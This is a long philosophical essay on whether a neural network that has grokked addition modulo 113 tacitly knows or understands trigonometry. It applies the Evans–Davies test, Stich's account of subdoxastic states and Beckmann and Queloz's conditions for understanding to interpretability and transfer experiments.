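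Evans distinguished tacit knowledge of this kind from belief. In an example that Wright retells, a rat avoids food that has made it ill. We may casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this supposed belief only makes the rat avoid the food. A person with the same belief might warn her family about the food, or feed it to an enemy. Evans thought that a speaker's grasp of an axiom was like the rat's state, because its only use is to produce judgements about what sentences mean.

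### Running the test on the network

In the network, sums correspond to sentences and numbers correspond to words. The list has 12,769 entries, one for each sum. The compositional theory assigns each of the 113 numbers a position on a circle and includes a rule for combining two positions to get the position of the sum. A natural language has unlimited sentences, so nobody could know one by having a separate state for each sentence. Modular addition, like Evans's tiny language, is small enough that the network could have a separate state for each entry on the list.

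The clearest result concerns acquisition. After memorising its training sums, Nanda and colleagues' network still failed on the others, just as a speaker with a separate disposition for each sentence would fail on sentences she had never heard. It later learned the remaining 8,900 or so together, as we would expect if one mechanism produced all the answers.

The network answered the training sums correctly both before and after grokking, but its answers came to depend more and more on the key frequencies. Behaviour alone could not have shown this change. Evans imagined two speakers who respond in the same way for different reasons, one with a list and the other with a theory. On the training sums, the network was at first like the speaker with the list and later like the speaker with the theory. So Quine's question about evidence can be answered here, even for sums on which the network's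 answers never changed.

The network is hard to classify between these stages, when it contained much of the general method but still failed on unseen sums. Linguists would see a possible gap between competence and performance here, because they usually attribute a speaker's slips to tiredness or limited memory, not to ignorance of grammar. Millière and Buckner suggest that a language model's failures may likewise not always show that it lacks an ability. They also warn that blaming every failure on interference makes a theory too easy to protect, unless there is independent evidence for the ability. There is such evidence for the network, because its restricted loss (the loss with only the key frequencies kept) began to fall before its performance on unseen sums improved. The general method was present, but the remains of the memorised solution were interfering with it.

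We can test for loss by removing a frequency. Deleting one entry from a printed table spoils only one answer, but removing a key frequency should weaken every answer in the same way. In an idealised network that weights its five frequencies equally, the right answer scores about 3.6 points higher than the candidate eight places away. Without frequency 35, this lead shrinks to about 1.6, whether the sum is 55 + 71 or 3 + 5.

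When Nanda and colleagues removed a key frequency, they measured the rise in loss as a single figure for the whole table, which doesn't show how the damage is spread over individual pairs. But they found that a weighted sum of the five waves cos(w_k(a + b − c)) explains 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. These waves depend on the inputs only through their sum, so the damage should be fairly even.

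Not every common cause of failure is evidence for the compositional theory, though. The network looks up 55 in the same row of its embedding table whenever 55 occurs, so damaging that row would affect all 225 sums that contain 55. The network's design guarantees this before grokking as well as after. A network that has memorised its examples also stores many of them in the same weights, so damage could spoil many answers at once without any common rule behind them. The test supports the compositional theory only if the answers fail in the pattern that the theory predicts.

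The design of a network can even give it tacit knowledge of a general fact. The network that He and colleagues trained modulo 23 had to treat 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as the same input, so whatever it learned about one applied to the other, even while it was memorising. It needed at most 276 separate answers instead of 529. By the Evans–Davies test, this network tacitly knew from the start that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, though its designers may not have intended to give it that knowledge.

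To test for revision, one could briefly train an already trained network on a few sums in which the symbols for 55 and 56 have swapped roles. If the network then swapped the two numbers in the rest of its sums, it would be behaving like the speaker who learns that "a" names Jack. If it instead memorised the new examples as exceptions, that wouldn't prove that it had no compositional theory before, since a person can also memorise an exception to a rule she knows.

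### The twenty-first axiom

So far, passing the test shows that the network has separate states for the numbers and a common method of combining them. The identities would be part of that method, so they correspond to the last axiom of Evans's theory, not the axioms about particular words.

Wright noticed that the axiom about combination causes trouble for Evans. The theory has twenty-one axioms, but Evans mentions only twenty states of the speaker. His definition of understanding a name already includes what the speaker does when the name appears with a predicate, so nothing is left for this axiom to describe. Yet the theory cannot derive the meaning of any sentence without it. If we applied Evans's definitions to the network, we might say that its dispositions to combine each of the 113 numbers correctly leave no separate role for an identity.

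In the subtitle of his 1987 paper, Davies asks whether a five per cent difference can matter, meaning the difference between twenty axioms and twenty-one. On his approach, it can matter if some further state helps explain the speaker's understanding of all hundred sentences. We would expect damage to that state to leave her unable to understand any of them, even if she kept everything she had learned about the separate words.

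The network has a good candidate for this further state. Its embedding table places the numbers on circles, and its neurons do most of the combining. If we damaged the neurons and left the table alone, each number would keep its position, but the network could not add. The twenty-first axiom seems less mysterious in the network than in Evans's speaker because we can point to the parts that correspond to it. We still have to decide the content of that axiom.

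### Which rule passes?

The angle-addition identities are true of all angles, but the network has no single mechanism that applies them even to all the angles it uses. With p = 113, every frequency places the numbers at the same 113 points on a circle, but in a different order. At frequency 14, for example, the number 1 lies 14 steps from the start. At frequency 35, the number 23 lies at the same point, because 35 × 23 leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 113.

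Anyone who knew the general identity could apply it to those angles whatever frequency they came from. The network mostly uses different neurons for different frequencies, and if we remove frequency 14, the neurons tuned to frequency 35 can still combine their angles. By the standard Evans applies to speakers, the network has something like five separate dispositions for the same job. Some parts, such as the attention heads that amplify the embedding, may serve several frequencies, but they don't do most of the combining. So by this test, the network does not have tacit knowledge of the general identity.

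A narrower claim is that the network tacitly knows five rules, each covering 113 angles at one frequency. We could state these rules as identities for cosines and sines or as rules about rotation. If we treat the cosine identity and the sine identity as separate axioms, we should expect to find a separate mechanism for each. The networks that He and colleagues and Yip and colleagues analysed don't seem to have separate mechanisms. A typical neuron in them helps to produce both the cosine and the sine of the combined angle, so removing it would affect both.

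The circle also has no natural starting point for measuring angles. We could turn the points for all the inputs by 20 degrees, and the points for all the answers by 40 degrees, without changing any of the network's answers. The cosines and sines would change, but each pair of turns would still combine in the same way. The rotation rule therefore describes the common mechanism better than the two identities do, although the rule and the identities are mathematically equivalent.

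Tacit knowledge of rotation would explain errors that tacit knowledge of the addition table's structure alone would not. A network reduced to frequency 14 should confuse 5 with 13, because they are neighbours on that frequency's circle. The table's structure includes the fact that adding 1 repeatedly takes us through all 113 numbers and back to the start, but it doesn't include distances. It therefore gives no reason to expect 5 rather than 12 as a wrong answer when the right answer is 13.

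A rule about positions on a circle can explain such errors, but the structure of the table can't. The best candidate for what the network tacitly knows is therefore roughly that, at each key frequency, one turn followed by another is a turn of their combined number of steps. Even this rule describes the neurons only approximately. For a Pizza network, we would have to describe how it reaches the same result through midpoints, and Swaroop's square-wave networks seem to track only rough positions.

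### Is the test too easy?

A pocket calculator that finds sines by the CORDIC method also passes the test, because it uses the same circuits for different target angles, and a fault in those circuits would affect its answers over a wide range of angles. It also applies the identities more generally than the network does. The network's five mechanisms each cover 113 angles, while the calculator can handle any angle that its digits can express. So if passing the test shows tacit knowledge of some trigonometry, the calculator has more of that knowledge than the network.

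Davies can accept this result, because his account doesn't treat tacit knowledge as belief or understanding. We use it to decide which of several theories that fit a performance also describes its causes. Two calculators may display the same digits when one looks up sines in a stored table and the other works them out by rotation, but the test identifies a real difference between them. Davies also restricts the account to processes that lead from one meaningful state to another. A marble in a chute conforms to laws, but neither its start nor its finish stands for anything, so the marble doesn't tacitly know mechanics.

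This reply defends the test but makes its result less interesting. Most people who ask whether the network knows trigonometry want to know whether it is in some way like a person who does. Learning that it resembles one type of calculator and not another doesn't tell them that. Moreover, a speaker's tacit knowledge of grammar helps produce beliefs about what other people have said, whereas the one-layer network's trigonometry doesn't help produce anything comparable.

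In the 1990s, critics of Davies's test made almost the opposite complaint, that it is too hard for neural networks to pass. A network may spread its processing over so many units that no single mechanism is responsible for any general pattern in its behaviour. The test would then class it with a lookup table, even if it handled new cases correctly. The network that adds shows that this need not happen. It combines angles using hundreds of neurons, but most of them fall into groups by frequency, and each group does a recognisable job for the whole table. Researchers had to discover this, and a network with a less orderly structure might add equally well and fail the test.

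### Structure without content

Wright's main objection is that even good evidence that one state helps to explain a speaker's understanding of every sentence containing "a" would not show that this state is knowledge that "a" names John. We could keep the list of a hundred statements and add the causal claim that a single brain state is involved in understanding all ten sentences containing "a". This would describe the same speaker equally well, and the added claim is not about names or what they refer to.

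We can do the same with the network. We can list its 12,769 answers and add that certain neurons help to produce all of them. We can also describe how those neurons are connected and what happens if we damage them, all without having to say that they hold any information about angles. The worry is especially serious because, as Power and colleagues pointed out, a table of sums modulo p − 1 can also be read as a table of products modulo p, so a mechanism with the right structure for one reading also has it for the other.

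Wright also complains that Evans's definitions are circular, since they explain tacit knowledge of a name in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. The network has a similar circularity. The point for 55 means nothing by itself, because we could move all the points and adjust the later weights to compensate. The circularity seems harmless here, because we can identify the embedding table and the neurons separately by inspecting the weights, and then describe what they do together.

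Wright's own suggestion starts from homing pigeons. To explain how a pigeon finds its way back from somewhere it has never been, we could first write a program that would get a suitably equipped machine home, which we can do without empirical research. Biologists could then investigate whether the pigeon's brain embodies that program. They would not have to suppose that the pigeon believes any of it, and the program's instructions need not match states of the brain one to one.

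This describes well how we came to understand the network. Gromov's weights show that a mathematician can work out an algorithm on paper, and researchers can then look for a similar one in a trained network. Wright's looser requirement also suits the neurons, since no single neuron corresponds to an identity. But he admits that philosophers urgently need to explain what it is for a system to "embody" information, so his suggestion leaves the question of content open.

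Davies answers the problem of content by starting the account with states that already have content, such as hearing a sentence and judging what it means, rather than with bare causes. He then asks which rule describes how a mechanism leads from one state to the other. If the input stands for two numbers and the output for their sum, the mechanism between them embodies a rule about numbers. To get a rule about angles, we have to ask what the network's intermediate states stand for.

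The values that met Harding's criteria are ambiguous in what they represent. The activity along one direction, for example, is proportional to cos(w_14(a + b)). It might represent that cosine, or it might represent the sum, using the size of the cosine as a code. It carries information about both. If we inserted the activity for 3 + 5 while the network was adding 55 and 71, we could say that the network was wrong about a cosine or wrong about a sum.

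The task favours interpreting the states in terms of the sum, because the loss depends on which number the network chooses. The height of a clock hand's tip is also the cosine of an angle, but people reading the clock take the hand's position to stand for an hour. If we interpret the network's intermediate states in the same way, the common mechanism embodies a rule that takes the positions of two numbers to the position of their sum. The rule is then about adding numbers by turning, and the cosines and sines belong to the code the network uses to do this.

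## Can the network use its trigonometry for anything else?

People who know the angle-addition identities can use them for more than adding on a clock. Suppose a builder wants to know how high a 10-metre ladder reaches when it leans at 75 degrees to the ground. The height is 10 times the sine of 75 degrees. If she remembers the sines and cosines of 45 and 30 degrees but not of 75, she can work it out:

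sin 75° = sin 45° cos 30° + cos 45° sin 30° = 0.707 × 0.866 + 0.707 × 0.5 = 0.966

The ladder reaches about 9.66 metres. She could also replace y with −y to get the formulas for the difference between two angles, or set x equal to y to get cos 2x = cos²x − sin²x. If the network could do things like this, we would have good reason to say that its cosines were about angles and lengths, and not just a code for adding.

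### Beliefs that combine with other beliefs

The philosopher Stephen Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, asks how beliefs differ from the other states that carry information and help to produce beliefs. He calls these other states subdoxastic, or below belief. One of his examples is an experiment on depth perception by the psychologist Bela Julesz, who showed each of a person's eyes a copy of the same random grid of black and white dots, with a patch of dots shifted sideways in one copy. People saw the patch floating in front of the other dots or behind them, but couldn't say why. Their visual system had registered the shift, but they had no belief about it.

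According to Stich, beliefs have two features that such states lack. People can normally report their beliefs and become conscious of them. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help someone reach almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then Chomsky is mistaken. If you also believe that the rule belongs to English grammar, you will probably conclude that he is mistaken. But if the rule is merely stored in the part of your mind that processes language, you won't draw that conclusion, however often you use the rule to understand sentences.

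Promiscuity is the easier feature to look for, because the one-layer network can't report anything and there is no agreed test for whether it is conscious of anything. But not everyone thinks promiscuity is the important feature. A later discussion with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who is ready to judge that a grammatical principle is true and believes that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but who isn't disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. If we think this person still believes the principle, then isolation doesn't rule out belief, and testing the network for new uses of its trigonometry can't settle whether it has any beliefs.

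The states that combine angles in the network are about as isolated as states can be by Stich's standard. They do nothing except take in the positions of two numbers and affect the scores for 113 candidate answers.

Stich adds that if we counted a subdoxastic state as a belief, we couldn't say which belief it was. We had the same difficulty deciding whether the network's mechanism embodies a rule about cosines, about rotation or about remainders. We can tell that the builder's belief is about sines because she applies it to a ladder. New uses of the mechanism would therefore help show what the network knows, as well as whether it knows anything.

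### Thinking other things about the same object

In 1982, Gareth Evans proposed a condition for thought, the generality constraint, that is much stricter than his test for tacit knowledge. According to *The Generality of Particular Thought*, the constraint is roughly that someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, that b is F, and so on, for some reasonable range of objects and properties. For example, if you can think that John is bald, you can also think that John is tall and that Mary is bald. The paper objects to arguments for a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one.

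The network does well on half of this condition, because whatever it can do with 55 in the sum 55 + 71, it can do with any of the other 112 numbers in the same place. But all it can do with 55 is add it to another number. It can't classify 55 as odd, or its point at frequency 14 as more than halfway round the circle from the start, although a researcher could work out both.

Judging the network only on sums, on the grounds that it only adds, would make the constraint too easy to be interesting, because a printed addition table also covers every combination of its numbers.

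### Questions the network can't receive

The network fails to find the side of a triangle partly because its inputs cannot represent the problem. The numbers occupy only 113 points on the circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. An angle of 30 degrees falls between the ninth and tenth points after the start, so no input represents it. The network also has no inputs for lengths or for any operation other than addition.

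We can still get the network to subtract. Because 113 − 55 = 58, subtracting 55 is the same as adding 58. If we give the network 71 and 58, it answers 16, which is 71 − 55. But we turned the subtraction into an addition before giving the network any input. The network also doubles angles whenever it adds a number to itself. In 55 + 55 = 110, the point for 110 is at twice the angle of the point for 55 at every frequency. But this doubling is only another entry in the addition table, whereas the builder derived her formula for cos 2x from another formula.

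Being unable to ask the network a question doesn't show that it lacks knowledge. Stich makes a similar point about people. Someone temporarily paralysed can't agree to anything, but she still has beliefs, because what matters is what she would say in normal circumstances. Perhaps the network's mechanism would also work on new angles. A researcher could bypass the embedding table and give the neurons the point for 30 degrees. The formula that Yip and colleagues derived for infinitely many neurons holds for every angle, so neurons like the ones they studied might well combine the new point with another about as accurately as usual.

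However, when the paralysis ends, the person can answer without learning anything new, whereas the network would need new inputs and outputs, and training to connect them to what it already has. So we have to ask how much it would have to learn, and how much its existing trigonometry would help.

### Moving parts from one network to another

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, tested whether parts of a network trained on one operation help with another. They trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, with an extra input to indicate the operation. After a network had grokked one operation, they took either its embedding table or its body (everything except the embedding and output tables). They kept that part fixed and trained the rest from scratch on a different operation.

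An embedding table from addition sped up the learning of subtraction, and vice versa, but both tables hindered the learning of multiplication. The body of a network that had learned addition did speed up the learning of multiplication, and a body from multiplication sped up addition.

Nguyen's study of multiplication, which found circles once the numbers were in order of their discrete logarithms, suggests why. Multiplication needs the numbers in a different order round the circle, so an embedding table from addition puts them in the wrong places. Both tasks combine two positions in the same way, so the body can keep doing this once a new table supplies the right positions. Modulo 97, the 96 nonzero numbers used in multiplication would sit at 96 equal steps round the circle instead of 97. If this explanation is right, the body was combining angles that it had never received while learning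 to add. Its mechanism would be more general than its training, even if the original network had no way to use that generality.

The results for subtraction make any simple explanation doubtful, though. A frozen body from addition couldn't learn a − b, yet it learned 2a − b. A frozen body from subtraction couldn't even relearn subtraction. It had done subtraction before, so it can't have failed for lack of the right method. Perhaps training couldn't find the particular embedding that the body had been tuned to. Learning with a frozen embedding table also shows little, because networks with frozen random tables grokked these simple operations too. The better evidence is that some tables made learning faster.

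Furuta and colleagues then tried more complicated expressions. The table below gives the smallest share of all pairs that a network had to train on to grok, for networks trained from scratch and for networks with a frozen part taken from a network trained on addition.

| Expression | From scratch | Embedding from addition | Body from addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 2a − 3b | 40% | 30% | 30% |
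| ab + b | 50% | did not grok | 30% |
| a² − b² | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | did not grok |
| a³ + ab | 90% | did not grok | did not grok |

The parts from addition helped with expressions close to addition and mostly hindered learning elsewhere. In the row for (a + b)³, the network with a frozen body from addition never learned the expression, while a fresh network did. This result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that the network has a general grasp of adding. The expression can be computed by adding the numbers and then cubing the result, and the cubing step needs only one fixed answer for each possible sum. A body that adds might therefore be expected to need only a suitable new output table.

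In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) moved embeddings between networks of different sizes. They used addition modulo 113 and trained on a quarter of the pairs. A network given a table of sines and cosines to start with learned to handle unseen sums at the same time as the training sums. General-purpose number embeddings from OpenAI didn't remove the delay between the two. Xu and colleagues then let a small network learn its own embedding and used it as the starting point for a larger one. The delay almost disappeared, provided the small network had itself begun to grok.

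The method also worked when the small network had no attention and the large one was an eight-layer transformer. The small network was getting only 30 per cent of unseen sums right when the researchers copied its embedding. Even so, training both networks took 74 seconds of computing time in total, compared with 393 for training the large one from scratch. A network with a very different design could therefore use what the small one had learned, although for the same task, adding modulo 113.

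*Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) comes closer to showing a new use. It reports that an embedding learned from sums of two numbers speeds up learning to add three or four numbers and to solve for unknowns in systems of equations. In one comparison, the average number of training steps before grokking fell from about 42,000 to about 10,000, with a lot of variation between runs. Finding an unknown can involve undoing an addition, so the embedding is useful for more than the sums it was learned from.

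### Reusing a part and using a fact

In the experiments with transferred parts, the researchers chose the part, moved it, and trained the remaining weights on examples of the new task. The part was useful in both tasks, but the network didn't find the second use itself. The builder notices for herself that 75 is 45 + 30 and applies what she knows.

A network that needs more training may still be using what it already knows, just as a student may need several worked examples before she can use the identities on a triangle. The number of examples a learner needs is more revealing. For the modulus 97, 30 per cent of the table is about 2,800 pairs. Someone who understands addition on a clock needs no examples of 2a + b if we tell her what the expression means, and could probably guess the rule from a handful if we don't.

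*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test. The researchers give a trained model a small amount of data about a new task and examine how it fills in the rest. If the model learned a theory from its original task, it should fill in the rest as that theory implies.

Their main example is a transformer that learned to predict the paths of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system. By Newton's law of gravitation, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The model predicted the forces poorly.

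To find out what law the model was following, Vafa and colleagues trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on the distance. With a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly, they found Newton's law every time.

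Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. A transformer trained on records of games nearly always predicted legal moves. They then trained it to attach arbitrary labels to board positions and tested how often it gave the same label to two games that had reached the same position. It scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect. A transformer without the earlier training on Othello games scored 0.708. The model trained on games tended to group positions that allow the same next moves, which is all it needed for its original task.

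These results are a reason to be careful about what we infer from success at one task, but they don't show how the network that adds would do on others. Orbits can be predicted well without Newton's law. Johannes Kepler did it from geometrical patterns before Newton was born, and the transformer may have learned something even less general. Nobody had found Newton's law inside the transformer before the test, whereas researchers have found the trigonometric procedure for modular addition and checked that the answers depend on it. The network that adds would therefore be a better case for testing whether a network that uses a law for one task can use it for others.

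### Grammars and skills are isolated too

Someone who thinks the network knows trigonometry can point out that Stich's leading example of an isolated state is a speaker's grammar, which many linguists call knowledge. They can argue that if isolation doesn't prevent a speaker from knowing grammatical rules, it shouldn't prevent a network from knowing trigonometric ones.

This reply works against anyone who says that every kind of knowledge must be available for new uses. But it helps the defender only a little, because people outside linguistics would usually say that the speaker knows English, not that she knows the rules linguists use to describe it. The corresponding claim about the network is that it knows how to add modulo 113. Depth perception is a closer match, since judging distance from the difference between two images is a geometry problem. Almost everyone with two good eyes solves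 it all day, and we don't usually say that they all know geometry.

Human skills also tend to be less isolated than the network's. A cyclist can ride an unfamiliar bicycle, or ride with a heavy bag on one shoulder, with little or no practice. The nearest equivalent for the network would be adding with a new modulus, but a network trained modulo 113 has no input that could indicate a different modulus.

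The defender can also say that Stich's standard is too high for people. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the beliefs we put into words are less sophisticated than they seem, that the states behind our unreflective behaviour are more sophisticated than they seem, and that both meet tests such as Stich's only imperfectly. Many students who can recite the angle-addition identities would not think of using them for the ladder. We don't say that these students have no knowledge of the identities, so it would be unfair to require the network to use them everywhere. But the students can use them somewhere, even if only in the next textbook question, and we have not yet found a second use for the network's trigonometry that requires no further training.

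### An experiment

A single network could be trained to add and subtract modulo 113, with a separate symbol for each operation. Furuta and colleagues have already trained networks on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, which grokked all three once the training set was large enough. In this new experiment, 20 of the numbers, including 55, would appear in many additions but never as inputs to a subtraction. After training, the researchers would fix the network's weights and test it on 71 − 55.

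If the network failed, its two skills would be isolated even though they concern the same numbers. If it answered 16, it would be using what it had learned about 55 from addition to do something it had never done with 55. That would be a modest success by the standard of the generality constraint, achieved without retraining. To check that the circles were responsible, the researchers could remove all but one of the key frequencies. The network should then confuse the same pairs of numbers in both operations. If subtraction were unaffected, the network must be using something other than the circles to subtract.

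They could then introduce a third operation, such as 2a − b, and count how many examples the network needs before it gets the rest right. As a control, they would repeat the test with the numbers shuffled, in case the network had become quicker at learning anything. If it needed thousands of examples of both versions, its ability to combine positions would be of little use outside the tasks that produced it. If it needed a few dozen for the ordinary version and thousands for the shuffled one, it would be reusing the circular arrangement of the numbers in a new task.

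Even this would be evidence of knowledge about rotation or remainders rather than trigonometry, because none of the questions concerns a length. To test for trigonometry, the researchers could add symbols for angles between those of the numbers, such as 30 and 45 degrees, and an output that reports a length. They would teach the network the sine and cosine of every symbol, but give it additions only for the original numbers. Then they would ask it for the sine of the sum of the 30-degree and 45-degree symbols.

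No entry in the addition table would help with this question. If the network failed, it might still have the sines and a way of combining angles, but no connection between them, like the speaker whose stored grammar never leads her to any conclusion about Chomsky. If it answered 0.966, and did equally well with other new pairs, it would have combined what it had learned about lengths with what it had learned about adding turns, as the builder does when she works out the height of her ladder.

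## Does learning the general rule amount to understanding it?

The builder shows that she knows the identities by using them on a new problem. Beckmann and Queloz, by contrast, think a network understands something when it stops relying on separate facts and finds the principle that connects them. Their main example is the network that adds modulo 113. If they are right, the fact that this network can only add limits what it understands but doesn't show that it understands nothing.

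### From concepts to principles

Beckmann and Queloz hold that understanding consists in seeing connections, so they sort the understanding they find in neural networks into three tiers, according to what it connects.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet has an internal feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The feature also affects what the model writes. When researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

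State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts, for example that Marie Curie was a physicist, and sometimes keeps those facts up to date. A network trained only on lists of moves in Othello developed an internal record of which discs were on which squares. After researchers altered the record, the network chose moves that were legal only on the board described by the altered record.

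Principled understanding connects facts through a rule that generates them, and a general procedure isn't enough for this. Many language models contain a mechanism called an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came after it. If "Jordan" followed "Michael" before, it suggests "Jordan" when "Michael" appears again. The mechanism works even on random words, but it has no body of facts to connect, whereas modular addition has the 12,769 sums.

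Beckmann and Queloz claim that the network's higher frequencies are more precise than its lower ones because they separate the right answer more sharply from its neighbours. But when the modulus is prime, every frequency gives the candidates the same 113 scores in a different order, so the gap between the highest score and the next highest is the same at every frequency.

### Six conditions

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to understand why something is so. Beckmann and Queloz collect the main proposals and argue that the circuit satisfies them all.

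| Condition | Their claim about the circuit |
|---|---|
| Explanatory connections | It contains a network of such connections |
| Truth | The trigonometric identities it relies on are true |
| Unification | It brings many mathematical facts under one principle |
| Compression | It replaces a store of memorised sums |
| Grasp | It gives the right answer for sums outside the training set |
| Justification | It has wide scope, works consistently and reflects a pursuit of simplicity |

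### Explanation and truth

One explanation of why 55 + 71 = 13 (mod 113) is that 126 is 13 more than 113. Another is that if we take 55 steps round a circle of 113 steps, and then 71 more, we end up at step 13. The circuit's computation resembles the second explanation. But a process can go through the steps of an explanation without understanding it. For example, pouring three litres of water into a tank and then another five follows an explanation of why 3 + 5 = 8, but the tank doesn't understand that explanation.

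The philosopher James Woodward has proposed a more demanding test. On this view, someone who understands why something happened can also say what would have happened if things had been different. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) connects this test with the idea of seeing how things hang together. The network can pass it for the two numbers it adds. If we change 71 to 72, it answers 14. But the answer also depends on the size of the circle, and if the circle had 114 steps, 55 + 71 would be 12. The network can't take that change into account, so it captures only part of what the answer depends on.

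The truth condition is harder to apply. Philosophers who say that understanding requires truth usually have in mind someone who explains burning by the release of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. However coherent her theory is, she doesn't understand burning, because her beliefs about it are false. The network has no corresponding beliefs about cosines. It relies on the trigonometric identities as a marble in a chute relies on the laws of mechanics, and that kind of reliance is not a cognitive relation.

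It is also hard to see how a network could fail the condition. If we reversed the signs in the identities, we would get a network that subtracts, and the identities it relied on would be just as true. If every possible circuit meets the condition, it can't help us decide which ones understand.

We could instead require the network's own steps to conform exactly to the identities, but many trained networks would fail. Swaroop's square waves don't satisfy the identities, and networks rebuilt from them still add almost perfectly. This wouldn't necessarily rule out understanding. As Chen and colleagues point out, some philosophers think that idealisations such as frictionless planes help us understand the world even though they are false. But if approximations are good enough, the network's understanding can't come from the exact truth of the identities. The network gets the sums right, so the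 truth condition gives much stronger support to the claim that it understands addition than to the claim that it understands trigonometry.

### Unification and compression

The circuit best fits the account of understanding as unification. In 1974 the philosopher Michael Friedman argued that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher later emphasised deriving many facts by repeating the same pattern of argument. The network has five circles instead of 12,769 separate sums. Each circle has 113 positions for the inputs and another 113 for the candidate answers, which makes 1,130 positions in total, and the network also needs a way of combining them at each frequency.

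Calling this a single principle overstates it, because the neurons that do the combining mostly differ from one frequency to another. Beckmann and Queloz describe the answer as the result of five separate calculations. But all five follow the same pattern and each covers the whole table, so Kitcher's version of the condition fits well.

Whether the network compresses the sums depends on what we measure. The weights leading into its 512 neurons alone number 128 × 512 = 65,536, about five times the number of entries in the addition table, so the table would take much less space to store. The claim that the network compresses the sums must be that all these weights do something we can describe briefly, which we couldn't if the network had memorised the sums one by one. Beckmann and Queloz cite research showing that networks become less complex by measures of this kind when they grok.

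In *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann explain why this kind of compression might matter. A model that captures the structure of its data predicts new data better, and so has less to store. For example, once we know that adding 1 to either number moves the answer one step round the circle, we don't need to record 55 + 72 separately from 55 + 71. Queloz and Beckmann think understanding gives people robust competence by compressing in this way, and that it can be deeper or shallower depending on the structure it captures.

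Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, reaches a similar view on different grounds. He says that a system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, is connected to its target in a stable way and supports reliable predictions. Following Dennett, whose slogan about competence is usually cited by the other side, he counts a regularity as real if its description is shorter than a list of the data and predicts the data much better than chance. The adding network seems to meet Freeborn's conditions for understanding.

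Freeborn also thinks the understanding in neural networks is usually "fractured": their internal quantities tend not to match the natural ones for the subject, and their skill tends to be spread over many pieces that each handle only a limited range of cases. Only the first problem is serious in the network that adds. It turns whole numbers into coordinates on five circles, which aren't the natural quantities for addition, but each circle covers every sum.

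Understanding must involve more than compression. A program that compresses files also finds regularities and avoids storing the same thing twice, but few people would say that it understands a novel it has compressed. To exclude such cases, Beckmann and Queloz require the network to grasp the principle as well as embody it.

### Does completing the table show grasp?

The evidence offered for the network's grasp of the rule is that it generalises correctly to "all inputs", meaning the roughly 8,900 sums that were not in the training set. The finite number isn't a problem, since no person could do infinitely many sums either, but the sums are all the same kind of question, which weakens the evidence.

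Grasping the rule also can't consist in answering these questions correctly. Chen and colleagues illustrate the point with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. One, called LOOK-UP, stores past observations and gets 83 per cent of a set of test questions right. The other, EQUATION, uses a law of physics that ignores air resistance and gets 76 per cent. If understanding consists in test performance, LOOK-UP understands falling better. But if performance is only evidence of understanding, we can still credit EQUATION with the better understanding because of how it works internally.

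Beckmann and Queloz have to take the second view, because a complete printed table gets as many sums right as the circuit does. For them, generalisation can show that the network has acquired the rule, but it leaves open whether having the rule in this way counts as grasping it.

Beckmann and Queloz cite the philosopher Alison Hills on the abilities that go with grasping. Her 2015 paper *Understanding Why* lists six. The table applies them to the fact that 55 + 71 = 13.

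| Ability | Does the network have it? |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of the fact | No |
| Explain it in one's own words | No |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason for it | Arguably, when its neurons go from two positions to the answer |
| Draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as 55 + 72 | Arguably, in the same way |
| Given the fact, supply the reason | No |
| Given a similar fact, supply the reason for that | No |

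So the network has at most two of Hills's six abilities. Even these are doubtful, because Hills means that a person draws the conclusion from information about why it is true, and the network's input is just a pair of symbols. To credit the network with these abilities, we have to count its intermediate activity as that information.

Not all explaining is verbal, which weakens the objection that several of Hills's abilities require language and are therefore unfair to expect of a system that only outputs scores. A carpenter who is bad with words can take a joint apart and show an apprentice which surface bears the load. She can identify why the joint holds and use that knowledge for something besides making joints. In the network's case, Nanda and colleagues identified the rotation as the reason for the answer, while the network uses the rotation only to score candidates.

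### Whose pursuit of simplicity?

The last condition is justification. Philosophers often require good grounds for a theory because someone who hits on a correct one by luck may not understand what it explains. Beckmann and Queloz say that the circuit has wide scope, that the network uses it consistently, and that it reflects a "pursuit of simplicity via weight decay".

Nanda and colleagues chose to use weight decay and set its strength. Weight decay shrinks every weight at every training step, whether or not there is a simpler solution to find. Once training stops, nothing in the network responds to simplicity. A scientist who pursues simplicity can compare two theories that fit the evidence and prefer the one with fewer assumptions, but the network never has two theories to compare.

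People's taste for simplicity influences which theories they accept, even if they didn't choose it and may have got it from evolution or schooling. The network has only the result of someone else's preference for simplicity.

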